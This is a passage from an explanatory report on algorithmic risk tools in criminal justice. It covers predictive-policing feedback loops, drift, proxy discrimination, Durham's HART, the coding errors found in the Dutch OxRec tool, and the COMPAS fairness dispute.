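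*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), compares different kinds of model. In its first simulation, two districts had equal crime, but one began with 80% of the patrols. A rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the 80/20 split. Naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, sent every patrol to the district that began with more after about 40 weeks. Even when the districts began with equal patrols, it eventually sent every patrol to one of them. Over ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times, which took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Logistic regression behaved in the same way, so using a model with a short formula does not prevent the problem.

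Residents' reports were less dependable in these simulations than in the urn model. When two districts had similar true crime rates but people in one reported crime more than twice as often, most patrols went to the district with less crime. If nobody reported anything, all the patrols could end up in the district where crime was easier to see, even if it had less crime.

In a second simulation, with 25 neighbourhoods and patrols concentrated on the top five, FRA started from perfectly accurate records. Even so, after a simulated year the estimates for those five were too high. FRA concluded that cleaning up historical data does little by itself, and had more success with mathematical limits on extreme predictions. The speed of these loops depends on FRA's assumptions, including that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to be detected. FRA also gave the software complete control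 over where patrols went, which real police forces rarely do.

### What happened in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a trial with real officers. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police gave patrols a daily map of twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. An aftershock algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the other days. The officers did not know who or what had selected them. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims.

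The original purpose was to see whether the algorithm reduced crime, which *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) had examined. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Estimates from such trials are often imprecise because small areas have few crimes to prevent. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) found the same problem even in a city with more property crime than Los Angeles.

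For arrests, the totals below combine the three divisions and adjust for the unequal number of days in one of them.

| | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in target areas: Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests in target areas: Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Arrests in target areas: White people | 20 | 32 |
| Crimes reported in target areas | 1,699 | 3,672 |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests, either in the target areas or across whole divisions. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests on the analysts' maps and 76% on the algorithm's. With so few arrests in the target areas, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but a real effect that large would also be hard to detect.

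Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled under the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the greater amount of crime there, and arrests per reported crime did not rise. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly, so the algorithm seems to have moved arrests more than it increased them. This is somewhat reassuring for the city as a whole, but less so for people who live in the target areas.

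The trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so if both had sent officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, the ethnic mix of arrests would have looked just as similar. The trial also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop because it lasted only 167 to 239 days in each division. The two kinds of map were also used alternately in the same streets, so any distortion that built up in the records could have affected both. Chapman and colleagues add that people connected with PredPol ran the study.

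Its results don't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug crimes that police mostly discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or offences that leave officers more discretion.

Researchers can measure how far forecasts differ from the true pattern of crime only in a simulation, because they know where every simulated crime took place. They need a field trial to learn what officers do with forecast maps. To find out whether a particular city has a feedback loop, they would have to measure how much its patrols add to the crime records used to retrain the software.

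### When supervision prevents the offence

Patrols tend to add records in the places a forecast picks out. Supervision can instead lead to fewer records for people with high risk scores. Kent and colleagues point out that if an intervention stops someone rated high risk from reoffending, that person still counts as a false positive in the data.

In the invented probation service, the client who is under 25, with a pending charge and an earlier conviction, has a score of 40%, so he has to report every week. Suppose that without supervision he would have committed a burglary and police would have arrested him. At one of the weekly meetings, his probation officer learns that he is about to lose his flat, and finds him another. The service has prevented the burglary, but the label in his file is 0, the same as for a client who was never going to offend.

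Suppose that 100 clients share his record, and that weekly reporting cuts the number whom police rearrest from 40 to 20. When the analysts retrain the formula on these cases, it gives such clients a score of 20%. This is below the threshold, so the next 100 do not have to report weekly, and police rearrest 40 of them. Retraining on those cases returns the score to 40% and restores the supervision. Each version of the formula gives a score that matches the rearrest rate in the latest data but is wrong for the next group.

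Adding supervision to the model as an input variable does not solve the problem. Estimating its effect requires comparing supervised and unsupervised people with the same record, but the threshold means that everyone with the same record gets the same treatment. Supervision can also raise recorded risk, because an officer who sees a client every week may notice offences that would otherwise go undetected. The outcomes alone do not show which effect is larger.

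Kent and colleagues reject switching a tool off just to see who offends, because the agency would be allowing harm that it could have prevented. They suggest that randomised trials that assign whole groups to different treatment could separate the effect of the intervention from the underlying risk. Such trials would need substantial resources and national approval. Without them, a tool that triggers effective help may look less accurate the longer an agency uses it, and staff may therefore stop trusting it.

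### When the population changes

New laws, police priorities and social conditions cause drift, a change in the population or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Drift makes the original model less accurate, so an agency that avoids contaminated data by never retraining will get worse predictions.

Montana, Nagin and colleagues measured drift among 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago (*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, 2023). They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. A logistic regression with a few well-known risk factors overestimated the younger group's chance of arrest by about 89%. A version with 35 factors overestimated it by 56%. Random forests gave similar results.

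The AUC does not measure the level of risk, so it showed little sign of this, falling only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger model. An agency that monitored only the AUC could have kept detaining people based on probabilities that were 50% too high.

Overprediction affected White, Black and Latino people alike, so the problem is separate from racial bias. Adding a recent arrest to the inputs reduced the overprediction but did not remove it. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have most discretion, made almost no difference. An earlier analysis of the same people attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing.

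Lowering every score by the same proportion would not have fixed the models, because the predictors' weights had changed too. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant lowered the predicted risk in the older group and raised it in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor. On average, only 53% of the younger people whom the old models placed in the top quarter for risk were also in the top quarter under models trained on their own generation.

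The sample represents ordinary young people in one city, not defendants, and it covers a period when arrests there fell steeply. Montana and colleagues expect similar problems in tools for defendants but have not tested this. Many of the trends behind the fall have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on recent data could err in the other direction.

One recommendation is to update systems more often, possibly with extra weight on recent cases. Ten or even fifteen years can pass between updates, and New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 without updating it until 2020. Even a diligent agency always has somewhat outdated data, because a label such as "rearrest within two years" takes two years to collect.

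### Durham's HART

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, faced all of these difficulties. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed it with statisticians from the University of Cambridge. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes HART as a random forest trained on about 104,000 custody cases from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 input variables, mostly about past offending, and its trees contained more than 4.2 million decision points.

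HART sorted people under arrest into low, moderate and high risk. People rated moderate risk, but not those rated high, could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it. The developers deliberately made the tool more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, calling overestimates "cautious errors" and underestimates "dangerous errors". Overestimates were cautious from the public's point of view, but a person wrongly rated high risk lost the chance to avoid prosecution.

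The first independent test used nearly 15,000 custody cases from 2013, only a year newer than the training data. Overall accuracy was 62.8%, down from the 68.5% estimated when the developers built the model. Among people who turned out to be high risk, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. The tool was designed to avoid dangerous errors, but it missed almost half of this group.

The inputs to Durham police's HART model included age, gender and, according to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham*, two kinds of residential postcode. The force also bought neighbourhood profiles from the data company Experian, with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* quotes a 2017 study of HART, which warned that if police targeted the postcodes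 with the highest forecasts, the resulting arrests would go into later versions of the model, in "an ever-deepening cycle of increased police attention". Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reported that some of the postcode information was being removed. HART scored people whom police had already arrested, so this cycle would also have required commanders to use its forecasts when planning patrols. Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, does not report that they did.

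Checkpoint created the problem that Kent and colleagues describe, because the programme aimed to prevent the offences that HART had forecast. Durham had a partial remedy in a randomised trial of Checkpoint among people with moderate forecasts, which University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* mentions. Such a trial leaves some of these people outside the programme, and their outcomes show what happens without it. The trial could not provide this evidence for people in the other two forecast categories.

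The same article reports that the developers were updating HART with newer data. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that when a police force changes its priorities, for example to focus more on hate crime, a human decision-maker can adapt at once but an algorithm may not.

Kent and colleagues date HART's use to 2018–2021, but figures that Fair Trials obtained under freedom of information law go back to 2016. Over the five years to 2021, police used it to assess 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and about 3,300 assessments were high risk. Random guessing among HART's three categories would be right about a third of the time, so Fair Trials is unfair to compare the later accuracy figure it cites, 53.8%, to flipping a coin. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART did slightly better than custody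 sergeants in a two-year pilot. Drift could explain the fall in accuracy from 62.8% to 53.8%, but the two figures come from different cases, so other differences between them may be responsible.

Durham stopped using HART in 2021. The force said the reason was "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" while meeting ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials notes that police forces usually justify such tools as a way to save money and time. Refreshing HART required two years of new outcomes, another validation study and another review of a model with millions of decision points. A short points formula would have been easier to review, but it would have required the same new outcomes and validation.

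## How can a system discriminate when it is never told a person's ethnicity?

Developers usually leave ethnicity out of a risk score, often because the law forbids officials to base decisions on it. The remaining inputs can still carry much of the same information, and an input that does this is called a proxy. The postcodes in Durham's HART, for example, could be a proxy for ethnicity wherever ethnic groups live in different streets.

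### Two proxies in an invented town

Suppose 2,000 people in a town are on probation, half of them from an ethnic minority. Within two years, police rearrest 40% of the minority clients and 20% of the majority clients. Within each group, neighbourhood and income make no difference to the chance of rearrest. The gap might be entirely label bias, caused by police watching the minority more closely. A model that includes ethnicity gives every minority client a score of 40% and every majority client 20%, and no other input improves its predictions.

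The developers now delete ethnicity and retrain the model only on whether a client lives in the east or west of the town and whether the client's income is low.

| Home and income | Minority clients | Majority clients | Rearrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, low income | 855 | 45 | 351 of 900 | 39% |
| East, higher income | 50 | 50 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| West, low income | 50 | 50 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
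| West, higher income | 45 | 855 | 189 of 900 | 21% |

The retrained model is not given anyone's ethnicity, but it still gives minority clients an average score of 37.3% and majority clients 22.7%. The two proxies reproduce a gap of 14.6 percentage points, which is 73% of the 20-point gap when the model used ethnicity.

Suppose the developers delete income as well. Everyone in the east then scores 38.1% and everyone in the west 21.9%, and the average gap is still 13.1 points. Deleting neighbourhood and keeping income gives the same result, because each input carries most of the information in the other. If the service counts scores of 35% and above as high risk, deleting income leaves the gap in that category unchanged at 81 points. With both inputs, 85.5% of minority clients and 4.5% of majority clients are high risk. With neighbourhood alone, the figures are 90.5% and 9.5%.

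How much of the gap survives depends on how well the remaining inputs predict ethnicity. Let E be 1 for a minority client and 0 for a majority client, and let π be the share of minority clients among people with the same remaining inputs. When the recorded outcome depends on ethnicity alone, as it does here,

$$\frac{\text{gap without ethnicity}}{\text{gap with ethnicity}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)}{\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

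With both proxies in the model, the share of the gap recovered is 0.182 ÷ 0.25, or 73%. Few real towns are so divided. If 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority lived in the east, and the same percentages had low incomes, the two proxies would recover 53% of the gap together and 36% each on their own. This assumes that address and income are unrelated within each group. Removing a proxy helps more when the other inputs do not carry the same information.

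The table also shows that a proxy for ethnicity affects people outside the minority. Police rearrest 20% of the 45 majority clients who live in the east on low incomes, but the model scores them at 39%. The 45 minority clients with higher incomes in the west score 21%, although police rearrest 40% of them. The model therefore disadvantages poor people of both ethnicities, but mostly the minority, because most of the poor belong to it. An auditor who compared only people with the same neighbourhood and income would find identical scores and might conclude that the model treated both groups alike.

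### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their ethnicity, as a model with an ethnicity input could do. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one ethnic group without adequate justification. In the invented town, deleting ethnicity ended the direct difference in treatment but left most of the disadvantage.

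Whether that disadvantage counts as discrimination depends on the justification. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate on algorithms in probation, the Institute accepts such inputs only if an agency shows that they substantially improve predictions and that it has no reasonable alternative. The agency must also keep monitoring quality, and the benefits must outweigh the harm to individuals and society.

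A correlation with reoffending is not enough to meet these conditions. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and whether ignoring them could make risk estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen, the responsible junior minister, answered yes to both and agreed that statistical differences between groups do not automatically amount to discrimination. But in the invented town, neighbourhood and income correlate with rearrest only because they reveal ethnicity. An agency would have to check whether the correlation persists among people of the same ethnicity, which requires data on ethnicity that many agencies avoid collecting.

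If low income raises the risk of reoffending within every ethnic group, a score that uses income will be more accurate, but it will still be higher on average for a poorer minority. The objection to using income is then partly about poverty itself, because a court may think it unfair to detain someone for longer because they are poor, whatever their ethnicity.

### How much depends on the way people build the tool?

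Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, accept that algorithms in American criminal justice have a disappointing record, including racial bias. They blame "shoddy construction" by the people who chose what the tools predict, which records they use and where the cut-offs fall, because the results are very sensitive to those choices. They reject the common explanation that machine learning is bound to fail on biased data.

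To limit the effect of officers' discretion on the label a system learns to predict, Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest using more serious offences, or convictions instead of arrests, though even arrests for violence are not a neutral record. Sometimes the label is the wrong thing to predict. Agencies often use predicted risk to allocate places on social programmes, when they need to know whom the programme would help. The riskiest client may gain nothing from a course that would keep a moderate-risk client out of trouble.

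Ludwig and Mullainathan call it "omitted payoff bias" when a tool is mistakenly built around one outcome although its users care about several. A judge passing sentence considers remorse and culpability as well as the risk of reoffending, so a reoffending score covers only part of the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan treat most algorithmic bias as an example of this mistake, because society cares about fairness and the developer optimised only accuracy.

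Developers also choose whom to train on, and weights fitted to prisoners in one country may not suit suspects in another.

Hiding ethnicity from a model sometimes preserves bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of White residents are. On average, a minority resident with four past arrests has then committed two of the alleged offences, the same number as a White resident with two arrests. A model without ethnicity has to treat every arrest as equal evidence, so it gives the minority resident a higher score. A model with ethnicity could learn that an arrest is weaker evidence for minority residents, but only if it is trained on a trustworthy label. If the label is rearrest and half of minority residents' rearrests are also false, the model will learn that they are rearrested often and may raise their scores. The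 correction would work better if the label were missed court dates, which police do not produce. Discrimination law, written with human prejudice in mind, may still forbid the correction.

Finally, someone has to weigh a missed reoffence against a needless flag, as Durham's developers did when they made HART lean towards overestimating risk. If a missed reoffence is k times as harmful as a needless flag, flagging a person does less harm on average than not flagging them once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + k). Applied to the invented town's model with both proxies, this gives:

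| Harm of a missed reoffence, relative to a needless flag | Threshold | Minority clients flagged | Majority clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Twice as great | 33% | 855 of 1,000 | 45 of 1,000 |
| Three times as great | 25% | 955 of 1,000 | 145 of 1,000 |
| Four times as great | 20% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

One judgment about harm decides whether the service flags nobody, everybody, or mostly the minority.

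Ludwig and Mullainathan offer a New York City pretrial tool as evidence that better design can reduce racial disparities. The city's old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new one, which their research centre helped to build, recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. The gap in recommendations almost disappeared, though judges' decisions still favoured White defendants by three percentage points. Part of the improvement may come from the threshold rather than the formula, since a tool that recommends release for almost everyone leaves less room for a gap, as in the first row of the table. The threshold is also a design choice, so this is consistent with their argument, but it makes the case weaker evidence for the quality of the new model.

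They blame weak regulation for the persistence of bad tools. American regulators require trials of a new medicine before doctors can prescribe it, but nobody has to test a risk tool before a court uses it, and the agencies that buy tools often cannot judge them. The argument is most convincing when a flaw has a known remedy, and less so when the necessary data do not exist, because no design choice can recover offences that police never recorded. The Dutch probation services provide a clear case of a flaw with a known remedy, in a simple regression formula.

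### The errors in OxRec

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates a person's chance of committing any new offence, and of committing a violent one, within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted its weights to the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and published the tool in 2016. The three organisations that run Dutch probation adopted it in 2018. Their staff must complete it whenever they advise a prosecutor or court about a suspect or offender, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year.

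The Dutch version has thirteen inputs, including age, sex, past violence, drug misuse, employment, income and a neighbourhood score. A probability of any new offence below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

In 2025 inspectors from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, examined the program's code, its version history and its design documents. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes three defects that had been there since 2018:

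- The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. This made prisoners look less risky than intended and everyone else more risky.
- The program treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, these people then got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
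- For general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 when the published value was 0.571, which made the scores of people who misused drugs too low.

The inspectors also criticised how the Dutch version handled two inputs from the Swedish original. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which was missing from the Dutch validation data. The program therefore scores everyone as if they did not have it, and underestimates the risk of people who do. The other was migration background, which the probation service dropped to avoid direct discrimination. The program instead gives every client 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

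Eleven of the thirteen remaining inputs are also defined differently than in Sweden. A Swedish prisoner counted as employed if he had paid work for at least four hours a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. When the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people before its introduction, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. They suggested the changed definitions might have contributed to the lower score.

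### A fifth, a quarter or one per cent?

To estimate the effect of the defects, the inspectors listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the score for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch program did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
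| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the program put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category, usually one that was too low. These figures compare two versions of a formula, so they don't show who went on to reoffend. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which readers could easily mistake for the share of failed predictions. Correct software with an AUC of 0.68 would also have misjudged many people.

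The figures also do not describe actual clients, because a list of every combination gives common and rare kinds of person the same weight. Half of the entries have a migration background, and half have a severe mental illness if the list treats it as yes or no. For entries with a migration background, part of the "error" comes from the service's deliberate decision to remove that input. The list also gives long prison terms as much weight as short ones, although many probation clients are suspects or offenders who are not in prison. The swapped formulas made those people's scores too high, so errors among real clients may be less frequent than 21%, and a smaller share of them may be underestimates.

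Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a different number, stating without explanation that risk was wrongly assessed in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. The most likely explanation is that this figure combines the error rates for the two kinds of score, 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violence. The share of combinations with at least one error would be 21% if every combination with a wrong category for violence also had a wrong one for general reoffending, 27% if none did, and 26% if the errors were independent. A quarter lies within that range, but "recommendations" is misleading, since the inspectors tested combinations of inputs and not reports on real people. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) was asked about the quarter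 and repeated the two separate figures.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes much of this. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) quotes an email in which he says that the errors arose when others built the tool into local software, without the original developers' involvement. The inspectors' findings support him on the three coding defects. But the omission of two inputs goes back to the Dutch validation, which the developers carried out, and they also supplied the 30.75%.

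Fazel also rejects the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because he and his colleagues revised the model for the Netherlands and published the results. They found that the Swedish formula considerably overestimated Dutch reoffending, so they scaled everyone's predictions down by the same factor. This brought the average prediction into line with Dutch records, but the claim is still partly right, because the relative weights of age, drugs and income come from the Swedish data.

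Fazel reports that in a simulation of 100,000 people, the errors made an average difference of about 1% in predicted risk. He adds that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness, so leaving it out should matter little overall, though it may matter a good deal for those who have one.

Fazel's 1% and the inspectors' 21% measure different things, so they may not conflict. The inspectors found that 75% of the general scores were too low, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest too high, by 6.2 points. The typical error was therefore about 5 points, but the average is only about 2 points if errors in opposite directions cancel. Many people can move from one category to another even when that average is small, especially if they are near a cut-off. If Fazel's simulated people resembled real clients more closely than the inspectors' list did, his estimate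 would be the better guide to the average effect, but not to how many people were put in the wrong category.

### Discrimination that nobody measured

Anyone can confirm the coding errors by comparing the program with the published formula, but the evidence that OxRec discriminates is much weaker. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, warned that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity and lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the tool included no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin.

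Neither reply answers the objection, because a variable can both measure poverty and stand in for ethnicity, as both inputs do in the invented town. The inspectors noted that neither the service nor the minister explained why the neighbourhood score would not be a proxy. They also found that in the following five years the service did not test for discrimination, carry out a human rights assessment or remove the input.

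The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it had a "minimal impact", changing probabilities by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If so, the service can hardly argue that the score makes predictions substantially better, which is one of the Institute for Human Rights' conditions. But a small effect also limits how much discrimination this one input could cause. Nobody knows what effect removing the income variable would have.

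The inspectors conclude that using the two inputs without meeting the Institute's conditions is prohibited. This is a legal judgment about a missing justification. Nobody has checked whether people with a migration background received higher scores than others with the same risk. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response, accepts that the inputs may lead to an indirect distinction and promises further study.

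Retraining OxRec on recent Dutch data, as the inspectors advise, should improve its accuracy but could make the proxy problem worse. They advise it partly because removing one input properly means estimating all the other weights again. In the invented town, the original model gave neighbourhood and income no weight when ethnicity was also an input. If the developers had kept those weights and given everyone the same average value for ethnicity, as the Dutch version of OxRec does for migration background, all clients would have scored 30%. Retraining without ethnicity gave weight to neighbourhood and income, which brought back most of the gap. The same could happen to OxRec if migration background still predicts recorded reoffending after accounting for the other inputs. The service would therefore need to compare scores across groups before and after retraining.

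### What probation staff learned about their own judgment

Probation policy describes OxRec as support for professional judgment, a "mirror" in which staff check their own assessment. They may depart from its result if they give reasons. In an internal podcast, however, trainers told staff that OxRec was reliable and that their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss. An AUC of 0.68 is better than a coin toss, but the scale the inspectors use classes it as "limited".

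The software showed staff OxRec's result immediately before the screen where they entered their final judgment, and it copied the percentage and category into the report for the court. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, where a first number pulls a later judgment towards it, and of automation bias, where people accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

Staff chose the same risk category as OxRec in 78% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that they deferred to it, because two competent assessments of the same person should often agree, and nobody recorded what staff would have concluded without the score. Of five staff members interviewed, some said that the score counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, or that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their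 assessment fully and could certainly disagree with OxRec. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history most influenced the final judgment of general risk, and that OxRec had the most influence on the judgment of violence risk.

Even sceptical staff had little chance of noticing the errors. The screen did not show the weights, so staff could not see why someone had scored 52%, and they often never learned whether a client had reoffended. An error of 5 points also does not look absurd, as a 90% risk for someone with no record might. Three simpler tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences show staff the points for each answer, and the inspectors found no coding errors in them.

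### A public formula and unchecked code

OxRec was unusually open. The developers had published its formulas and weights in a freely available journal article, and probation staff told courts in their reports when they had used it. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published Dutch court rulings. But the article describes the formulas as designed, so readers cannot tell from it what the probation service's computers calculate. Calculating a few clients' scores by hand and comparing them with the scores on screen would probably have exposed the swapped formulas. The service had too few software tests to catch them.

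In a 2020 answer republished by PONT Data&Privacy, the minister defended OxRec with research showing that it was about as accurate as similar tools. That research tested the formula before the service put it into use. By 2020 the service had been running a different calculation for two years, and nobody had measured that calculation's accuracy.

No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations. They had no plan for testing the tool again after introducing it and had never retrained it, although they had been collecting Dutch data since 2018. They had also not carried out the privacy assessment that European data protection law requires for this kind of profiling. On 15 December 2025, the *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry in the government's Algorithm Register still listed the tool as in use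 and left the field for an impact assessment blank. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines whether the EU's newer AI law covers such a formula.

The inspectors told the service and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen said that suspending it earlier would not have been responsible, because staff needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice. During the suspension, staff continue to assess risk, using measures such as review by a colleague instead of the score. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made the improvements.

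Van Bruggen told Coenradie that there was no known case of anyone demonstrably receiving a wrongly heavier punishment because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, because the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid also says that nobody can now reconstruct whether the errors changed the advice, let alone a court's decision. If the service has kept the answers staff entered, it could still run the corrected program on past clients and count how many had the wrong risk category.

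## Can a risk score be fair to groups with different recorded reoffending rates?

Nobody compared OxRec's scores across ethnic groups. Journalists made that comparison for COMPAS in 2016, and it started the best-known argument about fairness in machine learning. The journalists and the company that sold COMPAS could both cite the same figures, but they disagreed about which ones must match across groups for a score to be fair. Mathematicians soon proved that those figures can rarely all match.

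### What ProPublica found in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, begins with two petty thefts in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. The woman had a juvenile record for minor offences, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man shoplifted tools worth $86. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for another theft. The two cases show how wrong a score can be about individuals, but they can't show that race was the reason, because the two people also differed in age, and youth raises a COMPAS score.

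ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides the evidence about groups. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these scores to about 80,000 criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They defined reoffending as a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

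To compare errors, they used 7,214 people who appeared to have two years of records. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, which combines COMPAS's medium and high categories.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

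Among people with no new offence on record, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new offence on record, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as flags, Black defendants with no new recorded offence were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged.

ProPublica also ran a regression to separate the effect of race from other influences. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same sex, age group, number of past offences and later reoffending. But the regression used only three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although COMPAS would probably score the younger one higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants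 in American data tend to be younger, so age may explain part of the 45%.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the data. ProPublica removed people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which inflated the base rate. Later researchers used a corrected dataset of 6,216 people. If the 998 people missing from it had all reoffended, the true base rate for the whole sample was 36%, not 45%.

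The mistake did not affect the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. But it made COMPAS look more accurate than it was. In the original data, 61% of all flagged defendants reoffended. If COMPAS flagged the 998 extra people at the same rate as it flagged other reoffenders, the correct figure is about 52%.

### Northpointe's reply

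In a 2016 reply published by Northpointe, its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. COMPAS did well by that standard, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. It also ranked people about equally well in both groups. By ProPublica's own calculation, it correctly ordered 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants and 62.5% of pairs of white defendants.

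On this view, the false positive rates differ because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. A larger share of Black defendants had a new offence on record, so a larger share had the characteristics that predict one. Some people with those characteristics never reoffend, and they count as false positives.

ProPublica's table largely supports the company's claim that a score means the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among people rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a recorded reoffense. As predictions of arrest, the scores of these Black defendants were therefore, if anything, a little low.

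COMPAS did not meet Northpointe's fairness standard in a comparison of men and women. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The dispute over race comes from two reasonable questions. A defendant who is not going to reoffend might ask how likely the score is to flag them anyway. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white. A judge looking at a flag would ask how likely this person is to reoffend. Among flagged defendants, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white did.

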